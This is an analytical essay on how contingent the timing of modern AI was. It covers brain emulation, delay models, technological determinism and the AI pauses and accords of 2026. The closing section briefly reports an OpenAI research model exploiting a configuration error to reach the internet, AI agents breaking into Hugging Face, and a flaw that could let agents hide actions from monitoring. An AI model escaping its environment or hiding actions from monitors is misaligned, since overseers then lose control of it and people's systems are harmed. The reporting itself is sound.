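Symbolic methods came back where the rules are few and exact. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and a program with fixed rules accepts or rejects each step. The neural network proposes steps that no one could have written rules to find, and the checker catches errors that the network would miss. Because checking is reliable and takes little compute, it also made AlphaProof's reinforcement learning possible. Mathematics suits this arrangement because a small set of axioms and rules covers nearly all of it, whereas Cyc had no such set for everyday knowledge.

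Other systems combine neural networks with search. In AlphaGo, the networks suggested promising moves, and a conventional tree search explored what might follow. Lenat and Marcus proposed something similar for common sense, in which Cyc would flag a language model's claims if no logical argument supported them, and the language model would flag Cyc's conclusions if nothing like them appeared in human writing. Such partnerships could have become common if history had gone a little differently. But in all these systems the neural network provides most of the breadth, so symbolic tools would have had a larger role but would not have led.

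### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing brain instead of relying on written rules or training. Technicians would preserve a brain, scan it in enough detail to see how its cells connect, build a computer model of every cell and run the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

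In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out what emulating a human brain would require. Tracing the connections between cells would require images with a resolution of about 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third, and software to turn those images into a model. Running the model would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second with simple model neurons, or about 10²² if each neuron's electrical behaviour were simulated in detail. The largest supercomputers reached the lower figure in 2022.

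The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations would probably come before other kinds of human-level AI. He compared emulating a brain to moving an old program that nobody understands to a new computer. Rewriting the program is hard, but an engineer can write software that imitates the old computer and run the program unchanged. Likewise, copying a brain would require good models of individual cells but not a theory of how the whole mind works. Hanson had also asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, long enough for emulations to come first. His reasoning was sensible, but he treated the pace of the years before deep learning as a guide to later progress, and the transformer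 appeared a year after his book.

By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for a small worm and for adult fruit flies. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Computers had traced these neurons, and researchers had corrected the tracing for only a small fraction of them. In a human sample of the same size, researchers had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

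### What a larger budget could have bought

In 2025 dollars, the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the worm in the 1980s to about $100 for young zebrafish in recent work. The figures in the table are these costs multiplied by approximate numbers of neurons.

| Brain | Neurons | At $16,500 each | At $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | $5 million | $30,000 |
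| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | $2.3 billion | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | $1.2 trillion | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | $1,400 trillion | $8.6 trillion |

The mouse and human figures at these prices are rough and probably too low, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. But they show that money alone could have done little earlier. The Fifth Generation project's budget, worth very roughly $950 million in 2025 dollars, would have paid for about 58,000 neurons at the worm's price per neuron, less than half of a fly's brain.

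A well-funded programme in the 1990s would have looked for cheaper methods and developed better electron microscopes. The other large saving came from software that uses neural networks to trace neurons through the images. Without it, people would have had to do far more of the tracing by hand. Anyone racing to emulate a mammal's brain would therefore have had a strong reason to develop deep learning first.

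A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain either. Biologists have had the worm's since 1986, and after almost 40 years their models reproduce only some of its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues identify the shortage of data as the more basic problem. A connectome shows which cells are connected, but leaves out much of how strongly and in what way they affect one another. To learn that, researchers need to record and stimulate a living brain and then map the same brain after death, which they have done in very few cases. They can record about half of the worm's neurons at once, and about 1 percent of a mouse's. Recording every neuron in a mammal runs into physical limits that a larger budget would not remove, because a living brain cannot be kept under a microscope for years as a preserved one can.

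Computing looks like the smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple mouse model needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single modern GPU can supply. The model also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven of the largest GPUs they consider. Storing the images is harder. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and even the best reported compression, 128-fold, would leave about 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes).

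The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation. Ten times as many could plausibly have mapped the fly's connectome several years earlier and produced a convincing emulation of the worm or the fly by now. It is much less plausible that they could have emulated a human brain before 2020. From the 1980s to 2025, the cost of mapping a neuron halved about every five years. At that rate, the cost of mapping alone would not fall to $10 billion for a human brain until the 2070s, though costs have recently been falling faster than that.

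### Which route was closest?

Of the routes considered so far, learning agents needed the smallest change to take the lead, since a stall in language models might have been enough. Symbolic systems that learned their own rules would have needed a larger change, a discovery that Lenat and others looked for but did not make. Even so, one good idea in the 1980s might have brought it about.

To lead, brain emulation would have needed several fields of biology to advance decades sooner and deep learning to arrive decades later. The delays estimated so far for missing chips, data or the transformer are all much shorter. It is harder to judge whether systems with common sense written entirely by hand could have led. Brains are proof that a working emulation is possible in principle, but nobody knows whether any number of rules like Cyc's would have been enough.

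## How much later could modern AI have arrived?

Each delay estimated so far is for the loss of one thing, such as graphics chips, ImageNet, the transformer or OpenAI. Together, the delays add up to between 7 and 20 years. But that total counts some of the waiting twice, because researchers can wait for two missing things at once.

### Ingredients that arrive in parallel

AlexNet needed an idea, a dataset and fast enough hardware. Nobody could build it until the last of these existed, and then somebody had to try:

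date of breakthrough = latest of (idea, data, hardware) + lag.

LeCun's group trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1989. ImageNet came out in 2009, and suitable gaming cards were on sale in 2010. AlexNet combined all three in 2012, two years after the last of them became available.

| Change to history | Idea | Data | Hardware | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1989 | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 |
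| Data four years later | 1989 | 2013 | 2010 | 2015 |
| Hardware five years later | 1989 | 2009 | 2015 | 2017 |
| Both | 1989 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |

Late data alone would have delayed modern AI by three years, and late hardware alone by five. If both had been late, the delay would still have been only five years, because the pictures would have been ready when the hardware arrived. The delays would have overlapped because the two projects were separate. Li's group did not need graphics chips to collect pictures, and Nvidia did not need ImageNet to sell cards.

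On this model, the idea could have come 21 years later without delaying AlexNet. That figure is too high, since researchers spent some of those years improving convolutional networks. But the model is consistent with gwern's view that using convolution in the 1970s would have sped things up "only a little". It also explains why Andrej, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, could not think of any single thing that would have brought AlexNet forward ten years. With the same lag, a breakthrough in 2002 would have needed both the data and the hardware by 2000.

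The delay between the data becoming available and someone training a neural network on it is the hardest part to predict. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* recounts that Sutskever expected neural networks to improve with more data, saw an opportunity in ImageNet and convinced Krizhevsky of it in 2011. If ImageNet had arrived later, when several groups already had fast code for graphics cards, someone might have tried it within months.

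The model also treats each ingredient as either present or absent, but researchers can make up for slower machines by using more of them. The earlier estimate of a three to six year delay without programmable GPUs allows for this. By that estimate, adequate hardware would have arrived between 2013 and 2016. A replacement for ImageNet would have come between 2010 and 2013, no later than the hardware, so the lack of ImageNet would have added no further delay.

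Improvements in method also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes to language models separately, and multiplying the results gave a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM. Making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. If training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, these gains are equivalent to 2.2 and 1.5 years of progress, respectively.

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggests that data usually arrives last. It looks at six well-known results and compares how old the algorithm and the dataset behind each one were at the time.

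| Result | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's translation system, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Google's image recognition, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

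The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets under three. This is good evidence that algorithms can go unused for a long time, but weaker evidence that data was the obstacle. The comparison leaves out hardware, which may have arrived just as late. Also, a dataset collected for a particular attempt will always be new, like the translation text that Google gathered in the same year it used it.

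### Was the computation for GPT-4 ready in 2020?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a similar argument about lags in *The future of AI is already written* to support the view that technology follows a fixed path. They claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible. As an example from AI, they say that enough computation to train a model at GPT-4's level became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They say they inferred the 2020 date from Nvidia's revenue, but they don't show the calculation.

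A rough calculation makes the date plausible. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training computation, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 60 times GPT-3's. A V100 chip sustaining 25 trillion operations a second does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in 90 days, so training GPT-4 in that time would have taken roughly 100,000 of them. At an assumed $10,000 each, the chips would have cost $1 billion, or about a third of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2020.

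The world probably had enough chips by 2020, but they were spread among many owners. One company might not have been able to buy and connect that many, so a date based on what one company could afford could easily be later. At 4.1-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of available computation moves the date by 1.6 years, nearly as much as the gap between 2020 and 2022.

The methods of 2020 would also have produced a weaker model with the same amount of computation. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018, but does not answer the question.

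An even bigger problem for the argument is that deep learning helped to pay for the chips. Deep learning's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales is uncertain, because the company's accounts do not separate it from other work. But Nvidia built circuits into the V100 specifically for deep learning, which it would have had little reason to do without customers who wanted them. If AlexNet had come in 2015, Nvidia would probably have sold fewer such chips by 2020, and the computation for GPT-4 might not have become available until 2022 or 2023. GPT-4 could still have followed two years later. A short lag is therefore evidence that companies move quickly once they have enough computation, but not that the computation had to be available by 2020.

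### Delays that carry forward

The steps after 2012 depended on one another much more than the ingredients of AlexNet did. Google's AI chip, the growth in training budgets and the founding of OpenAI all followed earlier successes in deep learning. Had the 2012 result come three years late, much of this would have started late too. Delays in a chain like this do add:

final delay = delay to the first step + extra delay at each later step − time made up.

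Commercial success makes later advances depend more on earlier ones. AI Impacts lists several ways that AI progress leads to more progress: better systems bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers and generate data for training. A company that hadn't released one product would have less money to develop the next.

Less computation would also have made better methods less valuable. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains in their reconstruction (measured logarithmically) to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. If growth in computation had been three years behind, researchers would have gained less from the transformer and had less reason to adopt it.

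A delay in computer vision would have delayed language models by a shorter time, because the earlier results in speech recognition would have led companies to hire some of the same people anyway.

### How much a late start can catch up

Late starters also find cheaper hardware, so an overhang of unused computing power can help them catch up. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every T years, a delay of d years divides the cost of the same training run by 2^(d/T). For a three-year delay, the divisor is 2.3 if the doubling time is 2.5 years and 2.8 if it is two years. GPT-3's final run, which cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million, would have cost about $2 million to $4 million three years later.

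That saving is small compared with how fast AI companies were increasing their training computation. At 4.1-fold growth a year, it rises 69-fold in three years. Cheaper chips would provide a 2.3- to 2.8-fold increase, equal to seven to nine months of growth. Companies would have had to increase their spending another 24- to 30-fold to make up the rest. A large company could have increased its spending that much at once for a run the size of GPT-3's if it had believed in the result, but doing so for a run costing $100 million or more would have been much harder.

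Money would not have been enough either. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that better AI also needs better algorithms and supporting infrastructure. AI Impacts argues that experience matters too, because a company will do a huge training run better if it did one a tenth the size the year before.

Other technologies provide little evidence of fast catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs for cases where an outside event had stopped progress and better inputs then let it recover. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

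This search was about government bans, though, and a late AlexNet would have been a different kind of interruption. Unlike a missing technical ingredient, bans frighten off investors and often leave permanent restrictions behind. AI Impacts left out a case that seems closer to a late AlexNet. Progress in optical cables stalled because the next design needed three changes to work together. Once engineers had all three, performance rose rapidly and did rejoin its old trend.

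The size of an overhang also depends on when the delay happens. Before 2012, sales to gamers paid for the development of faster graphics chips, whether or not anyone trained neural networks on them. By the 2020s, AI was one of the main markets for these chips, so a pause in AI would have slowed their development too. Hardware would therefore have become much cheaper during a delay to AlexNet, but less so during a delay to GPT-4's successor.

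### A plausible range

The table adds up delays at four steps on the way to ChatGPT, using the estimates from earlier sections and rounded values in between.

| Step | Small delays | Middling delays | Large delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result like AlexNet's | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| The transformer or something similar | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| A model like GPT-3 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 3 years |
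| A popular chatbot | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Total | 2.75 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Total after savings from cheaper chips | About 2 years | 4.5 to 5 years | 9 to 10 years |

The last row assumes that cheaper chips recover a fifth to a quarter of the delay, as in the three-year example. A chatbot like ChatGPT would then have arrived around the end of 2024 with small delays, in 2027 with middling ones and in about 2032 with large ones.

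Every column assumes that something went wrong at all four steps, which is unlikely. If only AlexNet had been three years late and everything else had followed at its usual pace, the chatbot would have come about 2.3 years late, in early 2025. Accidents could also have sped things up. In the comments on his 2023 post about RLHF, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, Christiano explains that independent influences partly cancel out. If a hundred of them each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the total typically changes by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than by $1 trillion. By the same rule, four independent accidents that each shift the date by two years in either direction would together typically shift it by four years rather than eight.

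A reasonable guess is that one or two plausible changes to history would, in most cases, have delayed something like ChatGPT by one to five years. A nine-year delay would require bad luck at every step and nobody willing to spend heavily to catch up.

### Would a later start have left less time to study AI?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think a later start would have been more dangerous. Researchers can learn a lot from weak systems that resemble the powerful ones to come, and they would have had less time to do so if deep learning had arrived late and then advanced quickly on cheap hardware. One participant in an online debate illustrated this with invented numbers, asking whether it is better to have ten years to prepare, with the right kind of system visible only in the last two, or six years with it visible throughout.

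*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, which imagines a history without people worried about AI, ends with this kind of catching up. By the start of 2027, companies with much better chips than those of 2024 are building systems at "GPT-6 level", though hardly anyone has studied the risks. But the story makes catching up easier by assuming a larger supply of chips. In it, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, has licensed its technology to several other firms.

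Opponents reply that a delay would still have given people more time. The field of AI safety was growing independently, and governments could have used the time too. One former OpenAI employee thought the overhang was real, and that avoiding it did more good than the extra safety research a slower start would have allowed at the time. But he still thought the case for acceleration was wrong overall, partly because a delay would have given the safety field more time to grow.

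How much later powerful AI would have arrived depends on how much of the delay companies would have made up. In the invented example, the right kind of system becomes visible eight years late but the powerful version arrives only four years late, so companies make up half the delay. If cheaper chips let them make up only a fifth to a quarter, a three-year delay postpones powerful AI by more than two years but leaves seven to nine fewer months to study the right kind of system first. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how useful research can be before anyone has such a system. Some safety researchers think most work done before language models was a dead end. If they are right, the extra years would have helped little.

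### Published estimates

Few people have published estimates of these delays, and most of them were writing informally.

| What is missing | Estimated delay | What is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release (Christiano) | 1 to 4 weeks | Human-level AI |
| ChatGPT's release (a critic) | 8 to 16 weeks | Human-level AI |
| Anthropic, up to mid-2023 (a forum comment) | 3 to 5 months | Advanced AI |
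| OpenAI's bet on scaling (a forum comment) | 3 to 7 years | A chatbot like ChatGPT |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (the imagined history) | About 3 years | A model as large as GPT-4 |

Christiano and his critic disagreed about how much ChatGPT sped up AI, but both accepted that it might have added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought this increase would bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and put the full effect of the release at one to four weeks. He thought people would soon have discovered what language models could do without ChatGPT, probably when GPT-4 came out. The critic thought the new money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment, which made it three to five times as important. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had set off a much more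 intense race between Google and Microsoft.

These figures are compatible with the earlier estimate that ChatGPT brought a surge in spending forward by three to twelve months. Most AI investment would have continued without the surge, so the arrival date of human-level AI would have moved by much less.

The estimate of a three-to-seven-year delay without OpenAI's bet rests on the claim that few organisations could have scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 and then trained it on human feedback, and that even fewer would have tried. Its author admitted to eyeballing the number. The delay is longer than the one to three years estimated earlier for a text generator like GPT-3, partly because it includes the further step to a chatbot. The estimate also assumes that Google would have been slow to act. Published computation figures can show what Google could have trained in 2020 or 2021, but it is a matter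 of judgment whether its managers would have paid for it.

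## What does this history imply for steering AI from here?

If one or two plausible changes to history could have delayed something like ChatGPT by one to five years, the timing of modern AI was fairly contingent. This should encourage people who want to slow AI down, or to change what kind of AI companies build, if someone could have made such changes on purpose and if AI is still as easy to divert as it was in 2012.

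### The case that little can be steered

Mechanize wants to automate the whole economy. The company could build either agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help people do them, but its founders, Barnett and colleagues, argue that the choice matters little because someone will build the agents anyway. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

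They first note that inventions depend on one another, so nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. They add that people with similar problems tend to find similar solutions, even without contact. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminium. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed apart from Europe's for over 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army.

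Their forecast for AI rests mostly on competition. They argue that a technology that offers large and quick economic or military advantages will spread, because any country that refuses it falls behind. Nuclear power looks like a counterexample, since regulation nearly ended it in the United States, but they reply that it was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric power could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Human cloning seems a better counterexample, but they answer that it would take many decades to give a country an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

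They also list restrictions that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to control strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Engineers who believe that full automation is coming regardless have less reason to refuse to work on it, so the founders benefit if readers accept their argument. That is a reason to check their examples carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The founders also concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, which is what many of their critics want.

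### Wheels, weapons and clones

Some inventions depend on earlier ones, which rules out some sequences but leaves many others open. Four inventions that depend on the same earlier one, but not on each other, can appear in 24 different orders. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* makes this point about computer security, where nothing forces people to develop better attacks before better defences. Drago wants engineers to build AI that assists people, and he also has a start-up to promote, Workshop Labs.

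He also disputes the Aztec example. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Historians often blame a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. The Mesoamerican case is good evidence that a society can know about a useful technology for centuries without adopting it. Mexico City has wheels today mainly because other people brought them. If any technology that eventually spreads counts as inevitable, he argues, no evidence could count against the theory.

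Drago thinks the claim about competition has the same fault. Whenever people restrain a technology, a determinist can decide afterwards that its advantages were too small or too slow. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues handle nuclear power and cloning, which they excuse for different reasons. But they say in advance that AI's advantages are overwhelming, so a worldwide halt lasting several decades would prove them wrong.

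The founders' nuclear example also supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Countries did build the weapons, but one commenter on an AI safety forum pointed out that the world's stockpile has shrunk since its Cold War peak and governments have avoided using it. Another commenter doubted that cloning offers only slow benefits, because a country could in theory copy its most gifted scientists. Even by the founders' account, the world has held back from cloning for a generation. If people had a generation to study advanced AI before anyone built it, that could greatly change how safely they built it.

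Drago's examples of successful steering are renewable energy and the Apollo programme. Governments subsidised wind and solar power before they could compete with coal, and Apollo gave makers of integrated circuits an early market. Both show that deliberate spending can speed up a technology's development. Drago also counts AI as an example, because Google published the transformer, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT when most of its staff doubted it would succeed. He concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. The delays estimated in earlier sections are much shorter, because other companies were working on similar things. Donors also gave OpenAI far less than the billion dollars he claims.

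His argument that people who thought automation inevitable would have no need to recruit anyone is weaker. A company can believe that a market will appear whatever it does and still want to enter it first. He also thinks talented people have unusual power over AI, since Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and then raised its offer by half. But Meta would be paying partly to have the researcher work there rather than for a rival, so the offer is weaker evidence of how much later the technology would arrive if the researcher worked on something else.

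### When competition decides

Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that the two sides can each be right at a different scale. Within one country over a few years, people's choices visibly shape technology. Over centuries and across many rival states, groups that choose badly fall behind in military and economic competition, and they either copy the winners or lose power to them. The survivors end up with similar technologies even though nobody had to choose them.

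This fits the case of the wheel quite well, since Mesoamerican societies could do without carts as long as none of their neighbours had them. It also suggests that the determinist view should hold when there are several serious rivals, the advantage is large enough to matter before circumstances change, and the rivals cannot agree on restraint. AI in 2026 meets the first condition and probably the second.

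The real disagreement is about the third. One forum critic of Barnett and colleagues objected that they treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when people can build better ways to reach agreements. Another participant replied that this might take 100 or 500 years, while the problem with AI would arrive in 10 to 50. Both may be thinking of a more complete solution than is necessary, since governments do not need to coordinate on everything to restrain one technology. A handful of them agreed to limits on nuclear weapons while remaining enemies.

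### Contingency is not control

Another critic answers the determinists with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. The critic infers that history depends on a few decisions by individuals, and that small differences accumulate into very different futures.

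But a history that is very sensitive to small events is also very hard to steer, because even a choice with large effects gives no control to someone who can't foresee them. Petrov had some control because he knew what his two options were and roughly what each would lead to. Alex Krizhevsky had no comparable knowledge when he trained AlexNet. He could have stayed out of the 2012 contest, but nobody could have told him how that would affect chatbots ten years later.

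The table applies this test to the main steps, showing who could have deliberately changed each one and what they would have needed to know.

| Step | Who could have acted | What they could have changed | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1970s | Research funders | The date, perhaps by years | That a method for training several layers was close |
| Programmable GPUs, 2006 | Nvidia, ATI | The date and the dominant supplier | That neural networks would become a large market |
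| ImageNet, 2007 | Grant agencies, Google | The date and who had access | That large networks would need so many pictures |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Who could use the design at first | How much other companies would gain from it |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI, Google | The date, by one to three years | That bigger models would gain useful abilities |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI, Google | The date, by up to a year, and the market leader | How popular a chatbot would be |

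In the earlier rows, a small sum of money might have shifted progress by years, but hardly anyone knew where to spend it. By 2020 OpenAI had a formula for predicting how much models improve with size, and a few other companies also had the means to build on it. So people learned where money would matter at about the time it became common for several groups to be able to do the same work. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general dilemma that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still hard to predict.

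In the simple model used earlier, delaying AlexNet would have been easier than hastening it. Hardware that came five years late would have delayed it by five years, but hardware that came five years early would have hastened it by only one, because the training images would still have arrived in 2009. Hastening a result requires supplying every missing ingredient, while removing one is enough to delay it. In practice, though, delaying AlexNet this way would have meant stopping companies from selling better gaming cards, and nobody else would have believed the reasons for doing so.

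OpenAI's founders are the clearest example of people who tried to steer AI. They helped to keep Google from controlling the technology alone, but they also made capable language models arrive sooner, which most people worried about AI did not want. They knew AI would be important, but that gave them very little basis for choosing which design to favour, and they did not foresee that language models would come before general agents.

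### Is the path more fixed now?

In 2012 almost any laboratory could try an unfashionable method on a cheap graphics card. Since then the industry has built its chips around deep learning, the method that won. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) observes that chipmakers now prioritise AI even at the expense of traditional scientific computing, and raises the concern that specialised chips could narrow the range of workable algorithms too early. He works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes such chips.

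By his figures, Google's first AI chip did 30 to 80 times as many neural network operations per watt as the alternatives. A method that could not use such circuits would need to be 30 to 80 times more efficient in other ways just to match its rivals' energy use. Estimates of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in 2017 run from about 7-fold to 77-fold, so even an improvement that large might not make up for needing different hardware. The handicap would be much smaller for a method that still relied on multiplying large tables of numbers, as the newer recurrent networks do.

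Software also makes switching harder. Yazdanbakhsh recounts how a processor design called EPIC failed commercially, partly because it needed a new instruction set and disrupted existing software. Capital spending also discourages switching, because a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to favour research that uses them.

AI agents that write software could strengthen or weaken this lock-in. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects them to create new dependencies, because whoever controls the AI used to make software will also influence what others can build. She worries mainly that Germany and Europe could lose the ability to make their own. But agents could also make it cheaper to rewrite old programs for an unfamiliar chip, which the makers of EPIC failed to achieve. It is too early to know which effect will be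 larger.

Close competition also limits what any one company can do. If the leading company stops and everyone else continues,

delay to the best available AI = the smaller of (length of the pause, lead over the next company).

The lead has changed hands about every seven weeks in recent years, so a company that stopped for a year might delay the best available AI by only a month or two. The effect could be larger if its rivals relied on its published ideas or also stopped.

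The industry's concentration does, however, make joint action easier. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can design them, make them or afford to buy them. Suppose *n* companies agree to a limit and each has a chance *q* of breaking it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all comply is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 10 percent, that chance is 73 percent for three companies, 53 percent for six and 12 percent for 20. The decisions would not really be independent, since one company's breach would tempt the others. A small group is also easier to inspect.

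Governments already try to influence AI by controlling chip sales. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes how the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips while licensing some sales, including Nvidia's H200. No one had similar control over AlexNet, because it needed only gaming graphics cards that anyone could buy in a shop. So a few governments may now find it easier to influence the pace and ownership of AI than in 2012, though the technical approach is probably more fixed.

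### Would a new paradigm buy time?

Some researchers expect language models to stall before they reach human-level ability. If so, the world might get a long delay without anyone having to steer. Scott Alexander argues against relying on this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In its simplest form, if *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within *s* years is

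*s* / (*t* + *s*).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9+3), or 25 percent. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. By the same calculation, the chance of an advance on that scale reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. He points out that people who think language models will succeed on their own expect general AI in about the same time.

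The same formula also allows for long delays. It gives a 31 percent chance of waiting more than 20 years for another advance like the transformer, and a 44 percent chance for another like deep learning. The results also depend on which discoveries one counts. Alexander lists the multi-layer perceptron (1967) as the landmark before deep learning, a gap of 43 years, but he also lists chain-of-thought reasoning two years after chatbots. He expects faster progress than the rule predicts, because there are now far more researchers and AI can help them. His argument is a reason not to treat a long wait as certain, but it doesn't show that a short wait is likely.

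He also expects companies to exploit a new method quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again. This overhang would be larger than the one a late AlexNet would have left, because companies have made chips cheaper and have also already bought them. If those chips did not suit the new method, though, developers would need to design others, which has typically taken two or three years.

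A stall would also be a poor substitute for steering because nobody would choose what came after it. Language models learned from human writing, and their written reasoning gives people some chance of noticing when they cheat. A replacement might lack both features. Researchers who wanted to keep them would have to work on designs with both before companies committed to a different design.

### The pauses and agreements of 2026

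In 2026 several companies and governments tried to restrain AI while it was advancing quickly. In July a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

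By the rule above, a pause of that length could have delayed the best available AI by 11 days at most. OpenAI's changes to how it trained its models may matter more. It barred the models from the internet, had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws this exposed. Earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

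Anthropic paused some of its training in 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace the development of frontier models. OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This suggests that companies can sometimes hold back despite competition. But each company gave up far less than the lead it would have lost by stopping for a year, so these decisions are weak evidence that competitors would accept a delay that seriously hurt their position.

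On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the Trump administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Outside auditors would then assess the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of each company's board would review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that no formal mechanism enforces the commitments, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

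After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the accord would hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also aim to hold their first board reviews by the end of January. The accord would change who makes decisions about powerful models if an auditor could hold up a release. So far, the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the published terms don't oblige them to stop training after a bad report.

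Existing law may give the government more power than the accord does. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation that could compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A federal task force is also considering how liability law could apply when AI companies cause harm. If courts made companies pay for the harm their agents cause, every developer, including those that never signed the accord, would have a reason to spend more on control.

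The United States and China have made less concrete progress, although their rivalry is one of the main reasons to think AI will be hard to restrain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they aimed to share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. A warning channel could keep an accident from turning into a conflict without slowing either country down, so both could accept it even if they expected to keep competing.

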